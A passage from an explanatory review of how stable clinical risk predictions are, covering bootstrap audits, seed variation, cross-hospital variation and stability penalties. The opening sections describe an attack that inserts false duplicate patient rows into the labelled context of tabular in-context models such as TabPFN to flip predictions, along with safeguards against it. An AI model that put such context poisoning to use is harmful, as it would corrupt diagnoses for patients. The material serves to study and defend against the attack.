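Alparslan thinks the models "infer soundly, but from forged evidence". The predictions follow the label of the copy, more copies have more effect, and genuine evidence can outweigh false evidence. Seventeen of the targets had a genuine duplicate in the context, and a single false copy did not flip the prediction for any of them in TabICL or TabPFN. If that view is right, the fault is in the table, and a model trained to ignore near-identical patients would also lose the corrections that true copies provided.

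But it is not clear that one copy should change the prediction this much. For the TabPFN targets whose predictions flipped, the probability of the wrong label rose from about 11 to 76 per cent, which multiplies the odds by about 26. That increase would be right if two identical records had the same correct label about 96 per cent of the time, since 0.963 / 0.037 is about 26. Two sets of 30 cell measurements that match exactly probably come from the same lump. A relapse, however, depends partly on chance, so two patients with identical readings can have different outcomes.

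Such disagreement is common in the mammography data, where the original context already contained identical rows with both labels for 29 per cent of the test rows. For those test rows, a copy with the opposite label would be ordinary, and the best answer is a probability between the two labels. TabICL and TabPFN flipped less often on mammography than on breast lumps, as they should. But on two other datasets, credit and jannis, where TabPFN's AUROC was about 0.85, one false copy flipped 15 per cent of its targets in credit and all of them in jannis. Both rates could be reasonable if identical records have the same label much more often in jannis than in credit, but Alparslan did not measure this.

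A fair redraw of patients can also flip a predicted label when the model has no fault. Suppose the ten context patients most like the target each had a 60 per cent chance of relapse. In about 17 per cent of such groups, fewer than half will relapse, and a model that follows the majority will predict no relapse. With 100 similar patients, this happens only about 2 per cent of the time. These flips show that the table is too small to determine the label reliably. They are probably common, since the median cohort in Wang and colleagues' collection has 107 people.

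In such cases the model should report a probability near 50 per cent. An auditor can check this by giving the model a random half of the table, then the whole table, and comparing its predictions for the targets it first labelled with 95 per cent probability. If the model's probabilities are right, those labels should still average 95 per cent after it has seen the other half, because new evidence should not push a sound prediction in a predictable direction. At most 10 per cent of the labels can then fall to a probability of 50 per cent or lower, since a larger share would pull the average below 95 per cent even if all the others rose to 100 per cent. If 30 per cent of the labels flip, the model is overconfident, even though every row is genuine.

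Replacing the table with one from another hospital is not equivalent to drawing a new sample from the same hospital, because the new patients may be a better or worse guide to the target patient. Wang and colleagues found that a predictor given only the site that supplied each patient's tissue reached a median rank correlation of 0.111, so some of a model's accuracy may come from identifying the site. If a predicted label changes when patients from the target's own site are removed from the table, the prediction may have depended on local treatment or record-keeping habits instead of the tumour.

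Reordering the rows or columns, or renaming the classes, adds no evidence, so any flip it causes is a fault. Biloš and colleagues found that reordering the columns could change accuracy on a dataset by up to 8 percentage points. *Robustness is Important* (2025) reports that irrelevant changes to the data affected TabPFN's predictions, although TabPFN's designers had tried to prevent this.

Sensitivity to column order is fairly easy to fix. Biloš and colleagues set TabPFN's column-position weights to zero, which removed its sensitivity to many reorderings without reducing accuracy. Mitra has no such weights, and at least 99.5 per cent of its labels stayed the same when Biloš and colleagues shuffled rows or columns. An auditor should run this shuffling test before any other, because a model that fails it will produce label changes that have nothing to do with the patients.

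### Protecting the context

The danger from false rows depends on when people can add them. If a hospital checks a table once and then freezes it, an attacker has to act before the check. But if the model reads a live database, a false row affects the next prediction, and the attacker can delete it afterwards. Alparslan considers the attack easiest for someone who records finished cases and also submits a new one. Some systems select the rows most similar to each new case from a large database, so an exact copy of the new case is certain to be selected.

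He recommends that organisations limit who can write to the source of the context and who can change the software that assembles it. They should also keep a record of the context behind each prediction. Without one, nobody can reproduce a result after the database has changed, or find a false row that someone has since removed. For PRTS, the record would also need to include the random gene codes. An auditor could use the same records to rerun old cases with altered contexts.

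The European Union's AI Act requires protection against attacks on the training data and input data of high-risk systems. Alparslan points out that a labelled context has features of both kinds of data, and he leaves its legal status open.

His third safeguard is to search the context for exact duplicates of the new patient before every prediction. This found all the false copies in his experiment. Without an attack, it raised an alarm for 2 per cent of test rows on average, but for 29 per cent in the mammography data. Ignoring duplicates that all have the same label would not help there, because the duplicates behind every alarm had both labels. A slightly altered copy would escape the search, and Alparslan did not test how many predictions such copies would flip.

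A check for suspicious labels might catch some of these. Wang and colleagues changed 10 per cent of the labels in 47 tasks and had PRTS rank the patients by how improbable their recorded labels were. Its average precision was 0.498, compared with 0.451 for a random forest. Putting all the false labels first would score 1, and a random order would score about 0.10. PRTS's ranking is good enough to help a person decide which records to review, but not to delete rows automatically.

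A more direct check would use TabPFN's weights. In Alparslan's study, the false copy had the largest weight in the context for 83 per cent of the targets that flipped after one was added. A program could remove the ten rows with the largest weights one at a time, rerun the prediction each time and report any row whose removal changes the label. This takes ten extra runs per patient and could reveal an altered copy that the duplicate search had missed. It would also flag some predictions that depend on one genuine patient, which a doctor may also want to know about.

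## Clinical risk models refitted on redrawn cohorts

Developers fit most clinical risk models once to a group of past patients, the development cohort, and keep only the resulting equation or program. These models do not read a table of labelled patients at each prediction, so an auditor who wants to measure the cohort's influence has to redraw it, refit the model and compare the original and refitted models' predicted risks for the same patient.

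This is the broadest form of the audit because the model changes along with the surrounding data, and only the patient's own data stay fixed. The aim is to measure how much a patient's predicted risk would ordinarily vary between equally careful studies of the same population, not to find the worst case.

### Drawing a new cohort from the old one

Researchers seldom have a second cohort, so they use bootstrapping. A program picks patients at random from the development cohort, putting each one back before the next pick, until the new sample is as large as the original. Some patients appear several times and about 37 per cent don't appear at all, a far larger change than the few per cent allowed in the single-cell tests.

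Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, recommend the following check for every new model:

1. Use the finished model to calculate a risk for each of the N patients in its development cohort.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample of N patients.
3. Fit a new model to that sample, repeating the original method as exactly as possible.
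4. Use the new model to calculate a risk for each patient in the original cohort.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are at least 200 new models.
6. Store each patient's original risk together with all the new ones.
7. Summarise how much they differ.

Step 3 has to redo any choices the developers based on the data. If they picked five predictors out of 20 because those five worked best, refits that keep the same five will make the model look more stable than it is.

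The procedure differs from a strict companion audit in one respect, because the target patients belong to the development cohort. A bootstrap sample may include a target's own record, with its known outcome, once, several times or never, so some of the variation in that patient's predicted risk comes from their own record. This hardly matters in a cohort of 40,000 patients, but it could in a cohort of 300 of whom 21 died. Testing patients from outside the development cohort avoids the problem.

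### Four levels of stability

Riley and Collins distinguish four levels at which a model can be stable or unstable. They illustrate these levels with simulated patients, whose true risks they knew. They fitted 1,000 models, each to a fresh sample, and applied every model to the same 100,000 people, whose average risk was 0.5.

- **The average risk.** With 100 patients per sample, 95 per cent of the models gave an average between about 0.42 and 0.58. With 5,000 patients, the range was 0.49 to 0.51.
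- **The distribution of risks.** Small samples also changed how the risks spread out between 0 and 1, and how well they matched the observed outcomes.
- **Subgroups.** For people with low values of the main predictor, the average risk varied mainly between 0.1 and 0.3 when the samples had 100 patients.
- **Individuals.** One person with a true risk of about 0.5 received estimates from 0.14 to 0.85 with samples of that size.

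A model can be stable at the first two levels but not at the others, because errors for different people partly cancel out in an average. For this example, a standard formula gave a minimum sample of 385 patients. At that size, the average risk and the match with observed outcomes were fairly stable, but individual risks still varied widely.

### The instability plot and its summary measures

A prediction instability plot shows each patient's original risk on the horizontal axis and the risks from all the bootstrap models on the vertical axis. Each patient appears as a vertical strip of 200 or more dots. If refitting changed nothing, every dot would lie on the diagonal. Two lines usually enclose the middle 95 per cent of the dots.

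Riley and Collins call this range a stability interval and avoid the term "confidence interval", which would imply that the patient's true risk probably lies inside it. The range shows only how much the result of one modelling method depends on the sample.

Let p_i be patient i's original risk and p_bi the risk from bootstrap model b, out of B models. The mean absolute prediction error (MAPE) for that patient is

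MAPE_i = (1/B) · Σ_b |p_bi − p_i|

and the average MAPE is the mean of this over all N patients. The word "error" is a little misleading, since nobody knows the true risk and the formula compares models only with one another.

Riley and Collins measure how often decisions change with the classification instability index, the share of bootstrap models that put a patient on the other side of a risk threshold from the original model. If a patient's original risk is 0.12 and five bootstrap models give 0.07, 0.09, 0.13, 0.15 and 0.20, the absolute differences are 0.05, 0.03, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.08, and their mean, the patient's MAPE, is 0.04. With a threshold of 0.10, the first two models would change the decision, so the index is 2/5, or 0.4. Averaging the index over all patients gives the flip rate, the share of patients whose classification changes in a typical redraw.

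### Deaths after a heart attack

Riley and Collins applied the procedure to GUSTO-I, a trial dataset of 40,830 heart-attack patients, 2,851 of whom died within 30 days. They first used ordinary logistic regression with seven predictors, such as age and blood-pressure problems. The average MAPE was 0.0027 with the full dataset and 0.03 with a random subset of 300 patients. With the subset, the bootstrap models predicted risks from 0.1 to 0.8 for a patient whose original predicted risk was 0.5.

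They then used 752 patients, the minimum by their sample-size formula. They fitted the model with the LASSO, a form of regression that shrinks the effects of predictors and drops the weakest. The average MAPE was 0.019, and a patient with a risk of 0.4 had a 95 per cent range of about 0.2 to 0.6. The average was higher for women (0.027) than for men (0.017), but Riley and Collins considered the gap too small to suggest unfairness.

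A random forest fitted to the same 752 patients with the software's default settings did much worse. Its average MAPE was 0.047, and a patient with a risk of 0.1 could get a predicted risk anywhere from 0 to 0.5. The default lets each tree keep splitting until single patients can determine its prediction, as in Alparslan's experiment with false records. When Riley and Collins limited the trees to a depth of three, the average MAPE fell to 0.019, the same as for the LASSO.

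The usual performance measures would not have revealed how much a patient's estimated risk varied between models. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, fitted a LASSO model with eight predictors to 500 of the GUSTO-I patients. Its AUROC was 0.82, slightly better than the 0.80 of a model fitted to the full dataset, and it stayed between 0.77 and 0.82 in 95 per cent of the bootstrap models. Yet across those models, a patient with an original risk of 0.2 received estimates from about 0 to 0.8, compared with 0.15 to 0.25 when the full dataset was used. With a threshold of 0.1, some patients whose original risk was 0.2 had a 15 to 20 per cent chance of falling below it in another model.

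### Two models of children's mental health

Developers have begun to publish these checks. In *Predicting 5-year-olds mental health at birth*, Butler, Spirtos and colleagues (2025) used information about the mother's health, the pregnancy and the family's circumstances to predict which children would have poor mental health at age five. Their data came from ELFE, a French study of children born in 2011, and included 9,768 children, 595 of whom had poor mental health at that age. They fitted a LASSO model, then refitted it on 1,000 bootstrap samples. Across the refitted models, a child with an estimated risk of 0.3 had a 95 per cent range of 0.22 to 0.41, and the average MAPE was 0.006.

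The same team built a similar model for seven-year-olds from 6,021 children in ALSPAC, an English study that began in the early 1990s. In *Predicting 7-year-olds mental health in the perinatal period* (Butler, Spirtos and colleagues, 2026), a child with a predicted risk of 0.2 had a range of 0.10 to 0.30, and the average MAPE was 0.008. The threshold for high risk was 0.08 in both studies, so both children would have stayed in the high-risk group across their full ranges.

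These examples are reassuring partly because they are unusual. Only 43 of the French children had a risk of 0.25 or more. In the English group, the median risk was 0.04 and the highest was 0.26. In the high-risk groups, 1,607 of 1,948 children in France and 608 of 750 in England had risks between 0.08 and 0.15, much closer to the threshold. Butler and colleagues plot the classification instability index and describe it as close to zero for most children except those near the threshold. Children near the threshold may include many of those to whom a health service would offer help.

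A stable model can still be inaccurate. Only about 12 per cent of the children in either high-risk group went on to have poor mental health, and both models had an AUROC of about 0.66. A model that gave every child a risk of about 0.06 would almost never change a child's label when refitted, but it would be useless for identifying children at higher risk.

### When the fitting method is itself random

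Refitting a neural network to the same data can change a patient's predicted risk, because training starts from random weights and processes the patients in a random order. A number called the seed determines both. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for individual-level prediction instability in machine learning for healthcare*, measured this effect separately from the effect of changing the data.

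They fitted each type of model 100 times to new samples of patients, then 100 times to one fixed sample with different seeds. They did this with 500 and with 5,000 training patients, using simulated data and GUSTO-I, and always tested the models on the same 10,000 other people. For each person they calculated two measures. The interval width is the distance between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the 100 risks:

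interval width = Q₀.₉₇₅ − Q₀.₀₂₅

The decision flip rate is the share of all pairs of models that put the person on different sides of the threshold:

decision flip rate = (number of pairs with different decisions) / (B(B − 1)/2)

This rate describes one person, whereas the flip rates for cells and heartbeats are shares of many targets. If 80 of 100 models put someone above the threshold and 20 put them below, 1,600 of the 4,950 pairs of models disagree, a rate of 32 per cent. The highest possible rate is about 50 per cent.

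The table shows the average interval widths for simulated people with true risks between 0.4 and 0.5, just below the decision threshold of about 0.53. Miller and Blume fitted logistic regression both with a standard method that reaches the same answer every time and with the random step-by-step method they also used for the networks.

| | 500 patients, new data | 500 patients, new seed only | 5,000 patients, new data | 5,000 patients, new seed only |
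|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, standard method | 0.260 | 0 | 0.081 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, random steps | 0.240 | 0.083 | 0.114 | 0.105 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 0.389 | 0.107 | 0.128 | 0.069 |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 0.491 | 0.137 | 0.154 | 0.093 |

With 500 training patients, the two-layer network's predicted risks for one person typically spanned 49 percentage points across refits, nearly twice the span for standard logistic regression. The decision flip rates were 40 per cent for the network and 30 per cent for logistic regression, and fell to about 16 and 10 per cent with 5,000 patients. All the models had similar accuracy, between 72 and 74 per cent with 500 patients and about 74 per cent with 5,000. However, the comparison favours logistic regression because Miller and Blume generated the simulated outcomes from a logistic model, so the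 networks' flexibility gave them little advantage.

In GUSTO-I, the risks predicted by the networks again varied more than those predicted by logistic regression. But much of the variation was among high-risk patients, whose predicted risks were so far above the 0.07 threshold that even a large change would not alter the decision.

Miller and Blume conclude that for flexible models, the seed alone can matter about as much as resampling the whole training set. Their figures fully support this only for logistic regression with random steps and 5,000 patients, where the widths were 0.105 and 0.114. For the two-layer network, the width from changing the seed was 28 per cent of the width from new data with 500 patients, and 60 per cent with 5,000. The proportion rises because a larger sample reduces the effect of which patients are included much more than it affects the randomness of the fitting.

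An audit that refits a model therefore needs a baseline from the same data, perhaps 100 refits to the unchanged cohort with different random seeds. Without it, an auditor of the logistic regression with random steps might attribute variation to the choice of patients when it would have occurred anyway.

Independent sources of variation combine roughly through their squares, so subtracting one width from the other does not isolate the effect of the patients. If each redraw of 5,000 patients also came with a new seed, the two-layer network's width from the data alone would be about √(0.154² − 0.093²), or 0.12, rather than the 0.06 that simple subtraction gives.

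Using the same seed for every run does not solve the problem either. The starting weights would be identical, but each training step would use different patients, so the runs would still diverge partly by chance. Even the LASSO can vary by chance, because developers often set the strength of its shrinkage by splitting the data at random.

### Changes that a bootstrap leaves out

A bootstrap sample contains only patients from the original cohort, so it can't show how a model would have differed if trained on patients from another hospital. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) tested this with models that estimate whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. They held 100 real patients from Leuven out of the training data and used them as fixed targets. They then varied the hospital that supplied the training patients (Leuven,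 Rome or Malmö), the type of model, the definitions of some measurements and the treatment of missing values. They fitted each of the 594 resulting combinations to 100 random samples, producing 59,400 models for each sample size. To reach large sample sizes, they generated synthetic patients resembling the real ones.

| | 400 training patients | 10,000 training patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average 95% range of a patient's risk, new samples only | 0.22 | 0.04 |
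| Average 95% range, all sources of variation | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Models that differ from the majority decision, new samples only | 6% | 1% |
| Models that differ from the majority decision, all sources | 12% | 11% |

More data nearly eliminated the variation that a bootstrap measures but barely reduced the rest. The average AUROC was 0.92 or 0.93 throughout. The extra variation includes the effects of changing the companions, such as replacing patients from Leuven with patients from Rome, and of changing the method, such as replacing regression with a random forest. Only the first belongs in a companion audit, and these totals do not separate the two.

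The choice of method alone can have large effects. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* estimates that 3.8 million people in England could be wrongly classified as needing statins, depending on the model. Most of that figure comes from whether the model accounts for changes in the rate of heart disease over time.

### Penalising instability during fitting

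Matijevic and Yau (2026), in *Bootstrapping-based regularisation for reducing individual prediction instability in clinical risk prediction models*, try to reduce the variation instead of only reporting it. They first fit 200 neural networks to bootstrap samples. They then train a final network on the original data, with a penalty for giving patients risks that differ from those of the bootstrap networks. The quantity that training minimises is

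L(θ) + (λ/N) · Σ_i (1/M) · Σ_m |log f_m(x_i) − log f_θ(x_i)|

Here L measures how badly the final network f_θ fits the outcomes, f_m is one of M bootstrap networks, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Each training step uses 100 of the 200 bootstrap networks. Because the formula compares logarithms, the penalty is the same for a change from 0.01 to 0.02 as for one from 0.3 to 0.6.

The penalty reduced the average distance between each network's risks and the median risk from the bootstrap networks. This distance fell from 0.059 to 0.019 in GUSTO-I, from 0.088 to 0.057 in data from the Framingham heart study, and from 0.092 to 0.071 in SUPPORT, a study of seriously ill hospital patients.

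The method appears to lose little accuracy, since AUROC showed no substantive difference in any dataset. But AUROC depends only on how patients are ranked, so it would miss a rise in everyone's predicted risk that moved more patients across a treatment threshold. Matijevic and Yau do not report calibration, which would reveal such a shift. The method also takes more computation because it needs 200 extra networks. Averaging those 200 networks takes almost the same computation and gave even more stable results. Matijevic and Yau prefer a single network because the 200 use the predictors in different ways, which makes the average harder to explain.

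There are two reasons to be cautious about the improvement. First, the penalty pulls the final network towards the bootstrap networks, and the test measures how close it came to those same networks. Second, the test does not repeat the whole procedure on redrawn cohorts to see how much each patient's risk changes. Doing this 100 times would require training about 20,000 networks. The method would probably still do better than ordinary training, because the median of many networks should vary less than any one of them, but how much better is unknown.

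The ordinary network's predictions also look surprisingly far from those of the bootstrap networks. If it behaved like one more bootstrap network, about 5 per cent of its predictions should fall in the most extreme 5 per cent of the bootstrap range. In GUSTO-I, 87 per cent did, and in the other two clinical datasets more than half did. The repeated result suggests that the ordinary and bootstrap networks differed by more than chance, although a single unlucky network could be wrong about many patients at once. Part of the gain may come from correcting that difference.

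### Whether the spread is a fault

A statistician might object that none of this reveals a defect, because any estimate from a limited sample would differ in another sample, and bootstrapping measures that uncertainty. Riley and Collins accept that some instability is inevitable. Barreñada and colleagues go further, arguing that a model is worth using if it improves results for patients as a group, even if an equally useful model would recommend something different for many of them.

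The objection is right about a fair redraw, where a wide range mainly shows that the cohort was too small, as with the labelled tables. Some flips also do little harm. If the benefits and harms of an operation balance at a risk of 0.10, a patient whose true risk is 0.10 loses nothing from either decision. About half of all refits will put that patient on each side of the threshold, however large the cohort is.

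But the objection doesn't apply to all of the variation. Riley and Collins fitted two random forests to the same 752 patients, and one had an average MAPE two and a half times that of the other, a gap that must come from the settings. Variation between seeds is even harder to defend, because a seed contains no information about any patient. Developers can reduce it by averaging several networks or by choosing a method that always reaches the same answer. The more stable of two methods is the better choice if they predict equally well, but if the less stable one predicts better, the choice depends on how much harm an inconsistent recommendation would do.

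### Using the range in a clinic

Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, suggest that doctors check how much of a patient's uncertainty range lies on each side of the treatment threshold. If 60 per cent of the bootstrap models put the risk below the threshold and 40 per cent put it above, the doctor might order another test before deciding. If the range is very wide, the doctor might disregard the model. One of their GUSTO-I models, fitted to 500 patients, gave a patient a risk of 0.24 with a range of 0.08 to 0.58, from fairly low to very high. CRASH, an online tool for head injuries, gives one hypothetical patient a 0.59 risk of death or severe disability, with a range of 0.477 to 0.693. That whole range is high, so the uncertainty is unlikely to change the decision.

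Taking account of this uncertainty can also change the estimate. In one example, a man would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer was at least 0.05. The fitted equation gave 0.051, but the average over the bootstrap models was 0.047, which changed the recommendation to no biopsy. With figures this close to the threshold, though, a doctor would do better to tell him that the model is too uncertain to settle the choice.

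Riley and colleagues want every model to provide the range, but they don't want doctors to show it to every patient by default, because it can be hard to understand and may cause anxiety. A representative of people with Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled a consultant telling the family that there was a 70 per cent chance of survival. The representative later wondered how reliable that figure could have been, and thought that knowing its uncertainty might have led to different treatment.

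Most published tools give only a single risk estimate, which would not have been enough to answer that question. To calculate a new patient's range, a hospital needs the bootstrap models or enough information about the original fit to reconstruct the variation. Developers who follow Riley and Collins's procedure already have at least 200 such models and could publish them with the original model.
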